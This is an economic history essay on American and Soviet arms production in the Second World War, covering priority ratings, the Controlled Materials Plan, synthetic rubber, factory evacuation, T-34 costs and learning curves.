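A priority rating helps an order only if most other orders don't have it. Officials gave the top rating, A-1, to almost everything they reviewed, because nobody would blame them for a high rating if the project was delayed. Contractors could pass a rating on to their suppliers, and they had the same incentive to overuse it. By November 1941 the government had to split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. It later added AA and AAA above them, and officials began to overuse those too.

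The number of top ratings was not tied to the amount of material available. The Board allocated metal three months at a time, but priorities had no expiry date and were not linked to those allocations. People in the system called a rating a "hunting license" because it let a manufacturer look for steel without guaranteeing that there was any. A factory with more top-rated orders than it could fill had to take them by date, so the Navy could receive electrical equipment for ships it would not launch for another year while the Army waited for something it needed urgently.

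The Board's first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan, which it made compulsory in the second half of 1942. Each manufacturer reported its products, orders, stocks and material needs to Washington. Officials added up the requests, compared them with national supply and told each plant how much it could buy. This let them balance the materials each plant received, so that a plant short of copper did not get steel it couldn't use. But officials also had to judge the needs of thousands of factories every quarter. Many manufacturers did not know which metals went into which priority products, and parts makers seldom knew where their parts would end up. The Board had too few staff, and the Army opposed the plan.

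### What the Controlled Materials Plan did

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board from the Army-Navy Munitions Board, announced a simpler system, the Controlled Materials Plan, on 2 November 1942. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. Since almost every weapon contained at least one of them, limiting these metals would also limit demand for labour, machinery and everything else.

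The Army, Navy, Maritime Commission and other claimants stated how much of each metal they needed. A committee at the Board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each claimant a quarterly total. The claimant divided its total among its main contractors, who passed shares to their subcontractors. Each order carried an allotment number down to the mill. Like a ration ticket, and unlike a priority rating, the number stood for a definite quantity of metal. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

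For the last quarter of 1943, the claimant agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel. The War Production Board expected a supply of 15.4 million but allotted just under 17 million, perhaps to keep pressure on the mills. The agencies then passed on allotments for only 15.9 million to their main contractors. Landon-Lane and Rockoff see this as a sign that steel was no longer very scarce, since few people would leave a valuable allotment unused. They also report that the office that obtained aluminium for aircraft plants seems to have overstated its needs and kept two sets of books.

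Landon-Lane and Rockoff use monthly figures to challenge the view that the plan made American mobilization succeed. Many historians have credited the plan because munitions output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943. But the plan took partial effect only in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when monthly output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. They found that growth in total output sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, with no acceleration in between. Ammunition was the only category that sped up during that interval, and it did so in February 1943, before the plan was in force.

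This is strong evidence that the plan did not cause the surge, but weaker evidence about planning in general, because the system tested arrived late. The tests also found no acceleration in total output in the months after the cuts of November 1942, which casts doubt on the idea that better coordination would have raised output dramatically. But the index counts a tank at full value even if it had to wait two years for a ship, so better planning could have produced a more useful mix of weapons without raising the index.

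Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the time needed to build factories determined when munitions arrived. The lead times for aircraft plants fit this explanation. A plant begun in the first half of 1941 that took the average 31 months to reach full operation would have done so between August 1943 and January 1944, about when total munitions output levelled off. If Landon-Lane and Rockoff are right, allocating metal perfectly in 1942 would have brought the peak forward only slightly, much less than starting the factories sooner.

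Metal was no longer the only shortage by the time the plan took effect. Shipbuilders could have enough steel for a quarter's ships but too few valves or motors to finish them. In February 1943 the Board began to control delivery schedules for critical parts, and in June it launched the Component Scheduling Plan so that each supplier would know which finished product its parts were for and when the assembler would need them. The Board simplified the scheme within a year because the paperwork took too long. Computers could do that paperwork faster, so this is one of the better wartime examples of a delay that AI might remove. Suppliers would still have to report truthfully, and a shortage of valves would still require more valve factories.

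### Machine tools

Machine tools had to come before most other war production. They are the lathes, milling machines, grinders and other powered machines that cut and shape metal parts, including parts for other machines. An engine factory cannot make engines without them, and tool makers need more of them to expand. Rising arms orders therefore increased demand for machine tools from both the arms factories and the tool makers themselves.

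Kuznets compared the number of tools that the 1942 programmes required with the rate at which makers were shipping them. He calculated that, at that rate, it would take more than two years to supply the tools of some types needed that year, so fewer than half of them could arrive on time. Even if a perfect planner had chosen which factories got them, some factories would still have been short of tools.

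Better choices at this stage would still have helped. In March 1942 the Planning Committee warned that the country was building more plants than it could use, and it repeated the warning in May and June. In April the Board began requiring its own approval for new plants, but it automatically approved those that the services requested. The new plants used up metal and labour, and some could never have obtained enough workers or raw materials to run. With fewer plants to equip, the tool makers could have supplied the important ones sooner.

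Once the rush for machine tools began, the remaining delay was mostly physical, because toolmakers could raise output only as fast as they could add capacity. Ordering that capacity earlier would have helped, so the War Department's decision in August 1940 to allow early tool purchases probably helped more than any later improvement in the priority ratings.

### Synthetic rubber

By April 1942 Japan had cut off more than 90 percent of American rubber imports. Tyres accounted for 70 percent of rubber use. The economic historian Alexander Field, quoted in Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026), observed that rubber had no satisfactory substitute in many critical uses, above all tyres.

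*Full Tide of War* describes the rubber shortage that officials faced that summer. On 1 July the country had 578,000 long tons of natural rubber, and it expected to import another 53,000 by the start of 1944. Military and other essential users would need 842,000 tons over the same eighteen months, even with nothing for passenger-car tyres. The shortfall was 211,000 tons. The programme called for about 516,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1943, including 400,000 tons of Buna-S, the main type suitable for heavy-duty tyres. A four-month delay would have left too little rubber for the armed forces and essential civilian transport.

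Buna-S is made from butadiene and styrene. Chemical companies could already make styrene, and existing tyre factories could use the finished rubber. Butadiene was harder to supply because it had almost no other use, according to Time's wartime report *The Die Is Cast*, so there was no established industry to expand. Producers could make it from petroleum or alcohol, and the choice became political because members of Congress wanted the alcohol to come from farm crops. In July 1942 Congress passed a bill to create an independent rubber agency with first claim on materials. Roosevelt vetoed it and appointed a committee under Bernard Baruch, who had headed American industrial mobilization in the First World War.

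In September, the Rubber Survey Committee recommended pushing the existing programme through and raising its planned capacity from 800,000 to 1.1 million tons a year. It also found several delays that better management could have prevented. A dispute between two agencies had held up butadiene plants, the Board's rubber branch had spent six weeks getting permission to share technical information, and nobody had taken up a Soviet offer to explain processes that Soviet factories had used for years. To save rubber while the plants were being built, the committee proposed petrol rationing and a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which would make tyres last longer.

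William Jeffers, a railway president, took charge of the rubber programme that month. Its plants needed the same valves, pumps and other parts as escort ships and aviation-fuel refineries. Time's *Business Struggle for Power* reports that in the end he got 43.6 percent of what he wanted. A planner could have settled the dispute over parts sooner, but until parts makers expanded, more parts for rubber would have meant fewer for ships or fuel.

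Denain and Rivière count four years to build the industry from near zero, with output growing 4.65-fold a year. As with heavy bombers, a tiny starting figure inflates the growth rate, so the four years are the better guide for a product with no existing industry. Those years include both physical work on plants and processes and the disputes the committee described, and the record does not separate the two precisely.

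The United States could have started making synthetic rubber in quantity earlier. Time reports that Edward Stettinius, of the National Defense Advisory Commission, had pleaded for 100,000 tons of it as insurance. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's industrial lending, thought it too expensive. Buna-S, a synthetic rubber, cost 25 to 35 cents a pound, while natural rubber cost 20 cents. Another agency took over the commission's work in January 1941, so Stettinius probably asked at least eleven months before Pearl Harbor. At the time of the attack, private plants in the United States could make 25,000 tons a year, all of it specialty rubber, and work on four government plants had only begun.

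In *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, Field blames such choices for the rubber shortage. He argues that people widely foresaw the danger and that the government could have reduced it by stockpiling natural rubber, growing guayule (a shrub that contains latex), or building synthetic rubber factories. By Pearl Harbor it had done little or nothing about any of these. In 1942 Congress provided $45 million for an emergency programme based largely on guayule, but this was too late for the crisis. Field holds Jones largely responsible for the slow progress on the stockpile and on synthetic rubber, and argues that the shortage hurt both manufacturing productivity and military capability.

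His case is most convincing on the stockpile, which needed no new technology. On paper, another 211,000 tons in warehouses would have covered the gap through 1943 without any synthetic rubber. But Roosevelt was also at fault, because he had approved Jones's cautious approach. Econlib's *Wartime Economic Planning* quotes Field's view that the President apparently expected to beat Japan quickly. A better production planner would also have needed to judge the war better, or be willing to pay for insurance that might prove unnecessary.

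American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program* calls the programme a triumph of industrial policy, while Field rejects the word "miracle". Judging the construction separately from the decision to begin it makes the two verdicts easier to reconcile. Building a large new chemical industry during a war was impressive, but the country had to rush because its government had waited to start.

### Which delays planning could have shortened

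The last column below is a judgement that assumes a planner with full authority and accurate information but only the technology of the time. The delays overlap, so their lengths do not add up to the total time lost.

| Delay | Documented length | Main cause | Would perfect planning have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting impossible military programmes | About 8 months, March to November 1942 | Services ordered separately and resisted cuts | Yes, almost entirely; the gain in total output is uncertain |
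| Replacing the priority system | At least 20 months, from the split of A-1 in November 1941 to July 1943 | Unlimited top ratings, then a shortage of staff to run new systems | Yes, mostly; the result might have been a better mix of weapons more than a larger total |
| Shortages of valves, motors and other parts | No overall figure | Late or inflated orders, poor scheduling and too little capacity | Partly |
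| Machine tools | More than 2 years' shipments needed in 1942, for some types | Limited tool-making capacity and too many new plants | Partly, through earlier orders and fewer unnecessary plants |
| Starting large-scale synthetic rubber production | Probably 11 months or more before Pearl Harbor | High cost and an expectation that natural supplies would suffice | Yes, if the planner had taken the risk of war with Japan seriously |
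| Building the synthetic rubber industry | About 4 years from near zero | New plants and processes, scarce parts and disputes between agencies | Partly; much of the construction time would have remained |
| Bringing a new aircraft plant to full operation | 31 months on average | Construction, tooling and training | Only a little once work had begun; an earlier start would have helped more |

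## Soviet arms production and what it cost the rest of the economy

American officials often knew what needed doing months before they had the authority to do it, but the Soviet government already had that authority. It owned the factories, decided what they made, controlled who could leave a job, and could imprison or shoot people who disobeyed. It also had far less time, because Germany invaded in June 1941 and within months had occupied much of the country's industrial west. Soviet factories still built almost nine times as many tanks in 1942 as in 1940, while the country's total output fell by a third over the same two years.

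Most of the estimates below come from Mark Harrison, an economic historian at the University of Warwick who has reconstructed much of the Soviet war economy from archives and official statistics.

### Preparation before the invasion

The Soviet Union began shifting its economy toward defence well before the war. According to Harrison (1994), in *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II*, defence took 8 percent of national output in 1937 and 17 percent in 1940. The specialised arms plants could not meet the rising targets, so officials also used civilian factories. Hundreds of these were making ammunition, tank parts or special steels before the German invasion, and in 1940 the aircraft ministry took direct control of many of its civilian suppliers.

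Factories, towns and ministries also had written plans for switching to war production. Planners had to assume that any war would quickly become a victorious offensive, so they could not realistically estimate what the army would need. Harrison (2008), in *Industry and the Economy*, considers much of this planning superficial or fanciful, but thinks it still helped because people knew to act at once when war came, even if they weren't sure what to do.

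The weapons were a poor investment. Soviet industry built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940, but the army lost much of its stock at the start of the war or found it unusable. The lasting benefit was experience with mass production. In the mid-1930s the government forced arms factories to adopt standard, interchangeable parts, despite resistance from engineers who liked to improve designs locally. Their changes had repeatedly interrupted production, and parts from different factories often did not fit together.

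Soviet factories could also raise output a good deal just by recovering efficiency they had recently lost, even though few workers or machines stood visibly idle. Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, reports that output per hour in Soviet industry fell by almost a fifth between 1939 and 1941. He thinks the most likely cause was strain from the purges, rapid rearmament and heavy investment.

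### Moving the factories

Soviet war plans relied on holding the frontier, so nobody had prepared to move the factories behind it. On the second day of the war, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank works in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals. On the third day, he ordered the evacuation of the country's main rolling mill for tank armour, at Mariupol on the southern coast, and set up a committee to organize the rest of the evacuation.

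The Soviet Union evacuated more than 1,500 enterprises by the end of 1941, and a smaller wave followed in 1942 as the Germans advanced on Stalingrad. The evacuation filled about a million railway wagons and may have involved as much as an eighth of Soviet industry's assets. Nearly half the factories went to the Urals, and most of the others went to the Volga region, western Siberia, Kazakhstan and Central Asia. Factory No. 183, the main producer of the T-34 medium tank, moved from Kharkov to Nizhny Tagil, a straight-line distance of roughly 1,800 kilometres.

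How soon an evacuated factory resumed production depended on what was available at its new site. The Kharkov tractor factory left in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. Other factories that moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. Factory No. 183 resumed production but missed its plan for the first three months of 1942, according to Military Review's *T-34*, a popular history. Meanwhile, the Stalingrad tractor plant became the most important T-34 producer, according to History of War's *T-34 Medium Tank Production*.

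Vasilii Emelianov, a defence industry manager whom Harrison quotes, described how workers in Chelyabinsk installed a press for stamping turret parts. In peacetime the job would have taken four to six months. The managers brought in camp beds and food so that work never had to stop, set a target of 17 days, and had the press running within two weeks. This account comes from a Soviet memoir about a heroic episode, and the workers had already laid the concrete foundations. Even so, it suggests that some installation times engineers regard as fixed depend on how many hours a day people work.

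Moving so much industry at once still caused a sharp fall in output. The table shows Harrison's monthly averages for each quarter.

| Monthly average | Jul–Sep 1941 | Oct–Dec 1941 | Jan–Mar 1942 | Apr–Jun 1942 | Jul–Sep 1942 | Oct–Dec 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2,200 | 1,059 | 1,247 | 2,001 | 2,463 | 2,768 |
| Heavy and medium tanks | 477 | 384 | 715 | 1,084 | 1,549 | 1,688 |
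| Light tanks | 184 | 348 | 845 | 1,029 | 818 | 512 |
| Cartridges (million) | 510 | 284 | 243 | 333 | 395 | 400 |

Aircraft output halved and took about a year to pass its earlier level. Output of heavy and medium tanks fell by only a fifth and recovered within a quarter, while light tanks, which were easier to build, made up the shortfall. Cartridge output did not regain its 1941 level until 1944. Moving factories caused only part of the disruption, since those that stayed in place also ran short of metal, power and transport. By the start of 1942 the railways were loading a third as many wagons a day as before the war.

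### Tank and aircraft output

Most of that fall doesn't show in the yearly figures, because high output in the summer of 1941 offsets it. The next table compares arms output with total output, using the GDP estimates in Harrison's *The USSR and Total War* (2005). The 1945 tank figure matches nine months of production, and the aircraft figure appears to cover the same period, so the multipliers for that year use both figures scaled up to twelve months.

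| Year | Tanks and self-propelled guns | m | Combat aircraft | m | GDP (1940 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2,800 | – | 8,300 | – | 100 |
| 1941 | 6,600 | 2.4 | 12,400 | 1.5 | 86 |
| 1942 | 24,700 | 3.7 | 21,700 | 1.8 | 66 |
| 1943 | 24,000 | 1.0 | 29,900 | 1.4 | 73 |
| 1944 | 29,000 | 1.2 | 33,200 | 1.1 | 87 |
| 1945 (nine months) | 22,600 | 1.0 | 20,900 | 0.8 | 82 |

Tank output doubled about every eight months between 1940 and 1942, then almost stopped growing. From 1940 to 1944, the annual multiplier averaged 1.8, a doubling time of 14 months. Denain and Rivière use a slightly higher wartime multiplier for Soviet tanks, 1.91. Combat aircraft output doubled every 24 months over the same four years. Tank counts understate the growth after 1942 because factories were replacing light tanks with medium ones. In 1943, total tank output fell by 3 percent, but output of heavy and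 medium tanks rose by 23 percent.

Munitions output as a whole grew more slowly than tank output. Harrison (1989), in *The Volume Of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937-1944*, found that it rose fourfold between 1940 and the peak in 1944, or 1.4-fold a year. In his index, the peak is 10 or 11 times the 1937 level, though he considers the earlier years less reliable. If the figures for those years are roughly right, output was already growing about 1.4-fold a year during the rearmament before the invasion, and it kept growing at that rate during total war, from a higher base and with much less territory.

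Harrison also compared how directly different countries approached their peak. He expressed each country's war production as a share of its wartime maximum and fitted an S-shaped logistic curve:

y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt))

Here y is output, k is the ceiling, t is time in years, a sets the curve's position in time, and b sets its steepness and is negative when the curve rises. Output takes 2 ln 9 / |b| years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling. Harrison estimates b at −1.80 for the United States and −1.32 for the Soviet Union, which gives about 29 and 40 months. He thinks the difference is small, and part of the Soviet curve is an extrapolation because Soviet output was already well above 10 percent of its peak in 1940. The comparison gives no evidence that the Soviet command economy raised output faster than the United States, where the government contracted with private firms.

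### How the T-34 became cheaper

Soviet factories got more tanks from their workers and materials partly by making each tank simpler. At Factory No. 183, engineers simplified 770 parts of the T-34 and eliminated 5,641 others, along with 206 items bought from suppliers. The time needed to machine a hull fell from 260 standard hours to 80. These figures come from Military Review, a popular history, so they deserve some caution. Weapons and Warfare, another popular history, repeats most of the parts figures and adds that Soviet factories built nearly all their tanks and self-propelled guns on three chassis and accepted a design change only if it made the vehicle simpler or cheaper. Paintwork was poor and welds were often crude.

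Tank Archives' *T-34 Prices* (2018) reproduces costs compiled by two specialists on the tank, Makarov and Zheltov. The figures are in thousands of rubles and cover the original model, which was replaced in 1944 by a version with a larger gun.

| Factory | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 183, Kharkov then Nizhny Tagil | 433.1 | 251.9 | 162.1 | 136.6 |
| No. 112 | – | 286.4 | 209.7 | 179.3 |
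| Stalingrad tractor plant | – | 309.2 | 179.1 | – |
| Chelyabinsk | – | – | 200.4 | 175.9 |
| No. 174 | – | – | 312.7 | 210.8 |

The cost of a tank at Factory No. 183 fell by 68 percent in three years. The largest annual fall, of 42 percent, came in 1941, when the tank was still new to the factory, so a series that starts in 1940 makes wartime management look more effective than one that starts in 1941. Some of the saving would have come anyway, since labour per unit usually falls as workers build more of a product. When Factory No. 174 joined the programme in 1942, each of its tanks cost almost twice as much as one from No. 183.

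According to Tank Archives' *Price of Tanks (1941-1942)* (2016), the price the state paid Factory No. 183 for a standard T-34 fell by 11 percent, from 269,500 rubles in 1941 to 240,000 in 1942, while the factory's costs fell by 36 percent. Officials may have set the 1942 price before the savings appeared. Costs are therefore a better guide to the savings than prices, and labour hours would be better still, because the government controlled wages as well as prices. Harrison finds that Soviet weapons in 1943 cost on average three-fifths of what they had in 1940 and also took fewer hours to make, so the savings were real.

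Factories varied widely around these averages. According to a wartime document translated by Tank Archives (2019), one factory took 2,700 hours to make the V-2 diesel engine used in the T-34, another took 1,800 and a third took 600. Its writer blamed directors and chief engineers for neglecting production methods. Some of the slower plants may also have had worse tools and newer workers, so the whole gap should not be attributed to management. Still, although the government could order factories to copy the best plant's methods, doing so everywhere would probably have saved a great deal more labour.

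### What happened to the rest of the economy

The growth in arms output coincided with a collapse nearly everywhere else. Harrison's employment estimates, in millions, show where people went.

| | 1940 | 1942 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 49.3 | 24.3 | 31.3 |
| Civilian industry | 12.4 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Specialised arms industry | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Armed forces | 5.0 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| Whole working population | 87.2 | 55.1 | 67.4 |

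The working population shrank by 32 million in two years, largely because Germany had occupied territory where many people lived. The arms industry gained fewer than a million workers, but its share of the country's rolled steel rose from 13 percent in 1940 to 49 percent in 1942. Its share of fuel and power rose from 19 to 75 percent, and of transport services from 11 to 44 percent. The official reports behind these figures may have used inconsistent definitions, but the shares clearly rose.

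Defence as a whole took more than 60 percent of national output in 1942, and Harrison's 1994 estimate was 70 percent. If the share was 60 percent and total output was a third below its 1940 level, the output left for everything else had fallen by roughly two-thirds. Investment stopped, and total consumption was half its 1940 level. Official statistics, which Harrison examines in *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945*, show total industrial production below its pre-war level until 1944 despite the extra munitions.

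Food was the most serious shortage. Before the war, nearly three-fifths of Soviet workers farmed, because each produced so little. The army took the men, horses and machines, and on one collective farm near Moscow, eight or ten women at a time pulled the plough. This limited how many workers could move from farms to factories, and pre-war prices did not reflect that limit. Because the country had little to spare, losing a tonne of grain did far more harm than it would have in Germany or the United States, and officials soon had to send some workers back to farming.

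### How close the economy came to collapse

Harrison argues that by 1942 the Soviet government had mobilized too much. Weapons output was climbing while the metal, power and food that factories and their workers needed were running out. The country was not replacing worn-out machines, its stocks of materials were falling, and there was not enough food and fuel to keep everyone alive. He estimates that at least 2,000 civilians died prematurely on an average day that year, in addition to about 9,000 soldiers. In his view, the war effort could not have continued like this for more than a few months.

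He also models how a collapse might have happened. Each citizen chooses between serving the war effort and looking after themselves, for example by stealing food or by seizing land in the hope of keeping it under German rule. When nearly everyone serves, the first few thieves do well, but the gains from theft soon shrink as more people compete for them and risk punishment, so the situation stabilizes with some cheating. If enough people defect, however, output falls and defeat looks likelier. People then gain less from serving and more from grabbing property before the enemy arrives. Beyond that threshold, every defection gives others a stronger reason to defect, and the war effort collapses.

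In the model, losing territory or food moves the stable situation closer to the threshold, and a large enough loss leaves no stable situation. Some people behaved as the model predicts. Crowds looted Moscow in October 1941 when they thought Stalin had fled, thieves robbed the evacuation trains, and farmers secretly agreed how to divide the collective fields. But the model is an illustration whose curves are not based on data, and Harrison accepts that nobody can measure how far the economy was from the threshold. The shrinking population and capital stock are better evidence. They show that the economy could not have continued as it was in 1942, but not how many more months it could have lasted.

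### What Lend-Lease added

The United States sent its allies war supplies under the Lend-Lease programme. Together with British aid, these supplies added about 5 percent to Soviet resources in 1942 and 10 percent in 1943 and 1944. The shipments included metals, fuels, processed food, and industrial and military equipment. The Red Army fought mostly with Soviet weapons, but it came to depend on foreign vehicles, radios, field telephones, fuel and rations.

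People have long disputed how much this aid mattered, and the same figures can support either side. Five percent of national output sounds small, and tank output had already jumped before aid arrived in quantity. But if about 40 percent of national output was left for non-defence uses in 1942, aid was worth an eighth of that, at a time when people were starving. Nikita Khrushchev recalled Stalin telling him several times that the country would have lost the war without it. Harrison takes a middle position. He thinks aid made collapse less likely, but would have been useless to a country that lacked the means or the time to use it.

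It is also hard to tell which Soviet activities the aid supported. A shipment of American food might feed soldiers and so leave more Soviet grain for tank workers, or it might let someone keep farming who would otherwise have gone to a factory. Counting only the foreign tanks and aircraft would therefore understate how much Lend-Lease contributed to Soviet arms production. This matters for forecasting because the Soviet expansion did not draw on the country's own economy alone, and outsiders supplied some of what that economy had stopped producing.

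### Whether command and coercion helped

Coercion helped most clearly with food supply. In the First World War, Russian peasants had kept more of their grain as manufactured goods disappeared from the shops, and hungry people in the cities turned to revolution. Stalin's collective farms gave the state first claim on the harvest and a larger share of it, so soldiers and city dwellers ate before the peasants did. Apart from besieged Leningrad, no Soviet city had a famine during the war. But creating this system had killed millions of people in the 1930s, and it also damaged farming, which made the harvest smaller.

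Coercion contributed less to factory output. Forced labourers made up only 68,000 of the 853,000 workers who entered the main arms ministries in 1942. The government put about 200,000 workers a year before military tribunals for leaving their jobs, but Harrison thinks this had a limited economic effect and helped mainly by convincing people that nobody could sit out the war while others worked. Output per worker rose in the arms industries of all the great powers, whatever their political system, and coal miners became less productive in Britain, Germany and Japan as well as in the Soviet Union.

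Central planning hardly functioned during the steepest part of the expansion. Gosplan, the state planning commission, kept writing plans that were already out of date and allocating supplies that no longer existed, while a few senior leaders ran the main arms industries by personal order. The government had no unified system for allocating labour until November 1942 and no central body for economic coordination until December, by which time arms production was within 5 percent of its wartime peak. The Controlled Materials Plan in the United States also came after most of the growth, so neither country offers much evidence that a comprehensive plan causes production to grow quickly.

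The command system let Soviet leaders put weapons before everything else, which caused much of the imbalance between arms production and the rest of the economy. In *Soviet National Accounting for World War II*, Harrison calls the mobilization of 1941 and 1942 "far-reaching, violent, and uncontrolled". The evacuation made the imbalance worse by moving huge factories to regions without enough housing, power or workers. The leaders had a reasonable case for putting weapons first, since saving steel mills for 1943 was pointless if the army lost in 1942. But they did not choose the balance carefully, and the recovery of 1943 owed more to victory at Stalingrad and growing foreign aid than to better planning.

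Germany is a useful comparison because its government also ran arms procurement through a large bureaucracy. It started with more productive industry than the Soviet Union and gained most of continental Europe's, yet in 1942 it built 6,200 tanks while the Soviet Union built 24,700. Harrison attributes this to the Soviet army accepting a few rugged designs in long production runs, while the German army wanted variety and constant improvement. In early 1944 German factories were making 42 types of aircraft and Soviet factories 18. He infers this explanation by ruling out other causes, which is weaker than direct proof, but it fits the falling cost of the T-34. If he is right, the choice of what to build mattered more than how much power the government had over its factories.

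### Redirection without growth

Between 1940 and 1942, Soviet tank output grew about threefold a year while GDP shrank by almost a fifth a year. The rise in tank output shows how fast a government could expand production of one product by taking resources from others and using them more efficiently, not how fast the whole economy could grow.

An economy also can't keep redirecting output on this scale for long. Defence's share of output doubled about twice between 1940 and 1942, which left no room for a third doubling. Any further growth in defence had to come from higher productivity, foreign aid or a larger economy, and the Soviet Union relied on all three after 1942.

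Fast mobilization does not necessarily shrink an economy. Most of the Soviet losses began with the invasion, and nobody can cleanly separate the output that Germany captured from the output that the Soviet government gave up to make arms. American GDP grew by almost half between 1940 and 1943 while arms production multiplied, but the United States had unemployed workers, ample food and no enemy on its territory.

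## Where the extra output came from

A country at war can raise arms output by putting idle workers and plant to use, diverting others from civilian production, lengthening the working week, building new plant, or getting more out of each hour of work. It can use up its idle workers only once and lengthen the week only so far, but new plant and better methods can keep adding output for years. A wartime growth rate is therefore a better guide to another economy if we know roughly how much each of these sources contributed.

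### The economy as a whole

US government purchases of goods and services rose from 9 percent of GDP at the start of the war to 44 percent in 1945, according to Ilzetzki. If the economy had stayed the same size, all other uses of output would have shrunk by almost two-fifths. But American GDP grew by almost half between 1940 and 1943, so the government could buy far more without taking much from other uses. The table shows the split between government purchases and other uses for several growth rates, with the economy's starting size set at 100.

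| Growth of the economy | Government purchases (from 9) | Everything else (from 91) | Share of extra purchases taken from other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (at its original size) | 44 | 56 | 100% |
| 40% | 62 | 78 | 24% |
| 50% | 66 | 84 | 12% |
| 60% | 70 | 90 | 2% |

At 50 percent growth, diversion supplied about an eighth of the government's extra purchases. This estimate is rough because it combines shares in current prices with inflation-adjusted growth, and the growth figure stops in 1943. Still, any plausible figure is far from the Soviet case, where the output left for everything else fell by roughly two-thirds.

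American consumers gave up surprisingly little. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, notes that real consumer spending dipped in 1942 but was higher in every year of the war than in 1940. People who couldn't buy new cars could still buy books and go to the cinema. Rationing and price controls make such figures unreliable, but if the figures are roughly right, the resources diverted to war production came mainly from private investment.

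Putting unemployed people to work also raised output. The unemployment rate fell from 10.9 percent in May 1940 to 1.5 percent in August 1945. With an unchanged labour force, that would raise employment by about 10 percent, enough to explain a quarter of the growth in GDP if the new workers were as productive as everyone else. Women, teenagers and older people who joined the labour force added more workers, but the armed forces took more than ten million people out of civilian life after 1941.

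Ilzetzki cites estimates that the American economy had no slack left by 1941. Yet Field (2025) reports in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that barely 5 percent of defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war came before Pearl Harbor. Idle workers helped the expansion start but could not have supplied most of it. The growth rate of aircraft output was highest in 1941, as the last of the slack disappeared, so applying that year's rate to a fully employed economy will probably overestimate growth.

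New factories and equipment raised total manufacturing output moderately. Field estimates that government-owned factories and equipment added 8 percent to the private stock of manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944. Even if private companies had added nothing, total capital would have grown by about 39 percent in three years. Economists usually find that increasing capital alone raises output by a much smaller percentage. Field gives capital a weight of 0.3, which implies that the new capital would have raised manufacturing output by about 10 percent.

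### Workers, hours and productivity in airframe plants

The aircraft industry's records allow a more detailed breakdown. Output by weight is the product of three factors:

output = workers × hours per worker × weight per hour

The weight of American aircraft deliveries rose thirtyfold between January 1941 and May 1944. Between the same two months, the weight of airframes per employee rose from 21 to 96 pounds, or about 4.6-fold, according to Levenson. Dividing the first increase by the second implies that the number of workers rose about 6.6-fold.

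Levenson's average does not separate longer hours from higher output per hour, so dividing the growth between them requires an assumption. Scherner and Streb's *Was armament minister Albert Speer really responsible for the German "armament miracle"?* reports from company audits that the aircraft maker Junkers lengthened its effective working week from 53 hours in 1938–39 to 58 in 1940–41, an increase of 9 percent. The table assumes the same increase at American plants. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share of growth is calculated from its logarithm.

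| Factor | Multiple, January 1941 to May 1944 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 6.6 | 55% |
| Hours per worker (assumed) | 1.1 | 3% |
| Weight per hour | 4.2 | 42% |
| Output by weight | 30 | 100% |

The assumption about hours makes little difference, because even if American plants had lengthened the working week by a quarter, longer hours would have accounted for only about 7 percent of the growth.

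The number of workers is less certain. Levenson's figures imply about 1.07 million employees in May 1944, when the whole industry employed nearly twice as many, so his average must leave out engine workers and perhaps subcontractors' workers. Subcontractors made about 30 percent of airframe weight during the war. If Levenson left out their workers, and their share rose from almost nothing in January 1941 to 30 percent in 1944, the airframe makers' own output per worker rose only 3.2-fold.

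*The Production Record* also gives a smaller gain in output per worker, from 1.05 pounds per employee per working day in July 1941 to 2.70 in July 1944. Total weight grew about twelvefold between those two years, so on this measure the gain accounts for 38 percent of the growth. Across these estimates, higher output per worker accounts for between a third and just under a half of the growth, and hiring more people accounts for the rest.

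Weight produced per hour can rise without people working more efficiently, because a heavy bomber may take fewer hours per pound than a small trainer, and workers also had more machinery. Comparing hours for one model at one plant avoids the problem of changing products. At Boeing's Seattle plant, the hours needed for each B-17 almost halved, from 35,400 in January 1943 to 18,600 a year later.

### The learning curve

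In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed a simple rule for such savings, and he later headed American aircraft production during the war. In its usual form, the learning curve relates the labour needed for a unit to the number already built:

hours for unit n = (hours for unit 1) × n^(−b)

The exponent b measures how fast hours fall. Engineers usually describe a curve by the percentage of hours that remains each time cumulative output doubles. On an 80 percent curve, the second unit takes 80 percent of the first unit's hours, the fourth takes 64 percent and the eighth about 51 percent. Setting 2^(−b) equal to 0.8 gives b = 0.32. The thousandth unit comes after almost ten doublings and takes 1,000^(−0.32), or about 11 percent, of the first unit's hours.

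| Unit | Hours on a 90% curve | Hours on an 80% curve | Hours on a 70% curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 70% | 48% | 31% |
| 100 | 50% | 23% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 11% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 5% | 1% |

A plant gets most of the benefit of learning early, when it can quickly double the number it has built. If a plant on an 80 percent curve keeps the same number of workers, its monthly output is proportional to N^b, where N is the number built so far. Monthly output is therefore proportional to t^(b/(1−b)), or about t^0.47, where t is the time since production began. When the plant has been running four times as long, it produces not quite twice as much per month. Learning alone therefore cannot keep output doubling at regular intervals.

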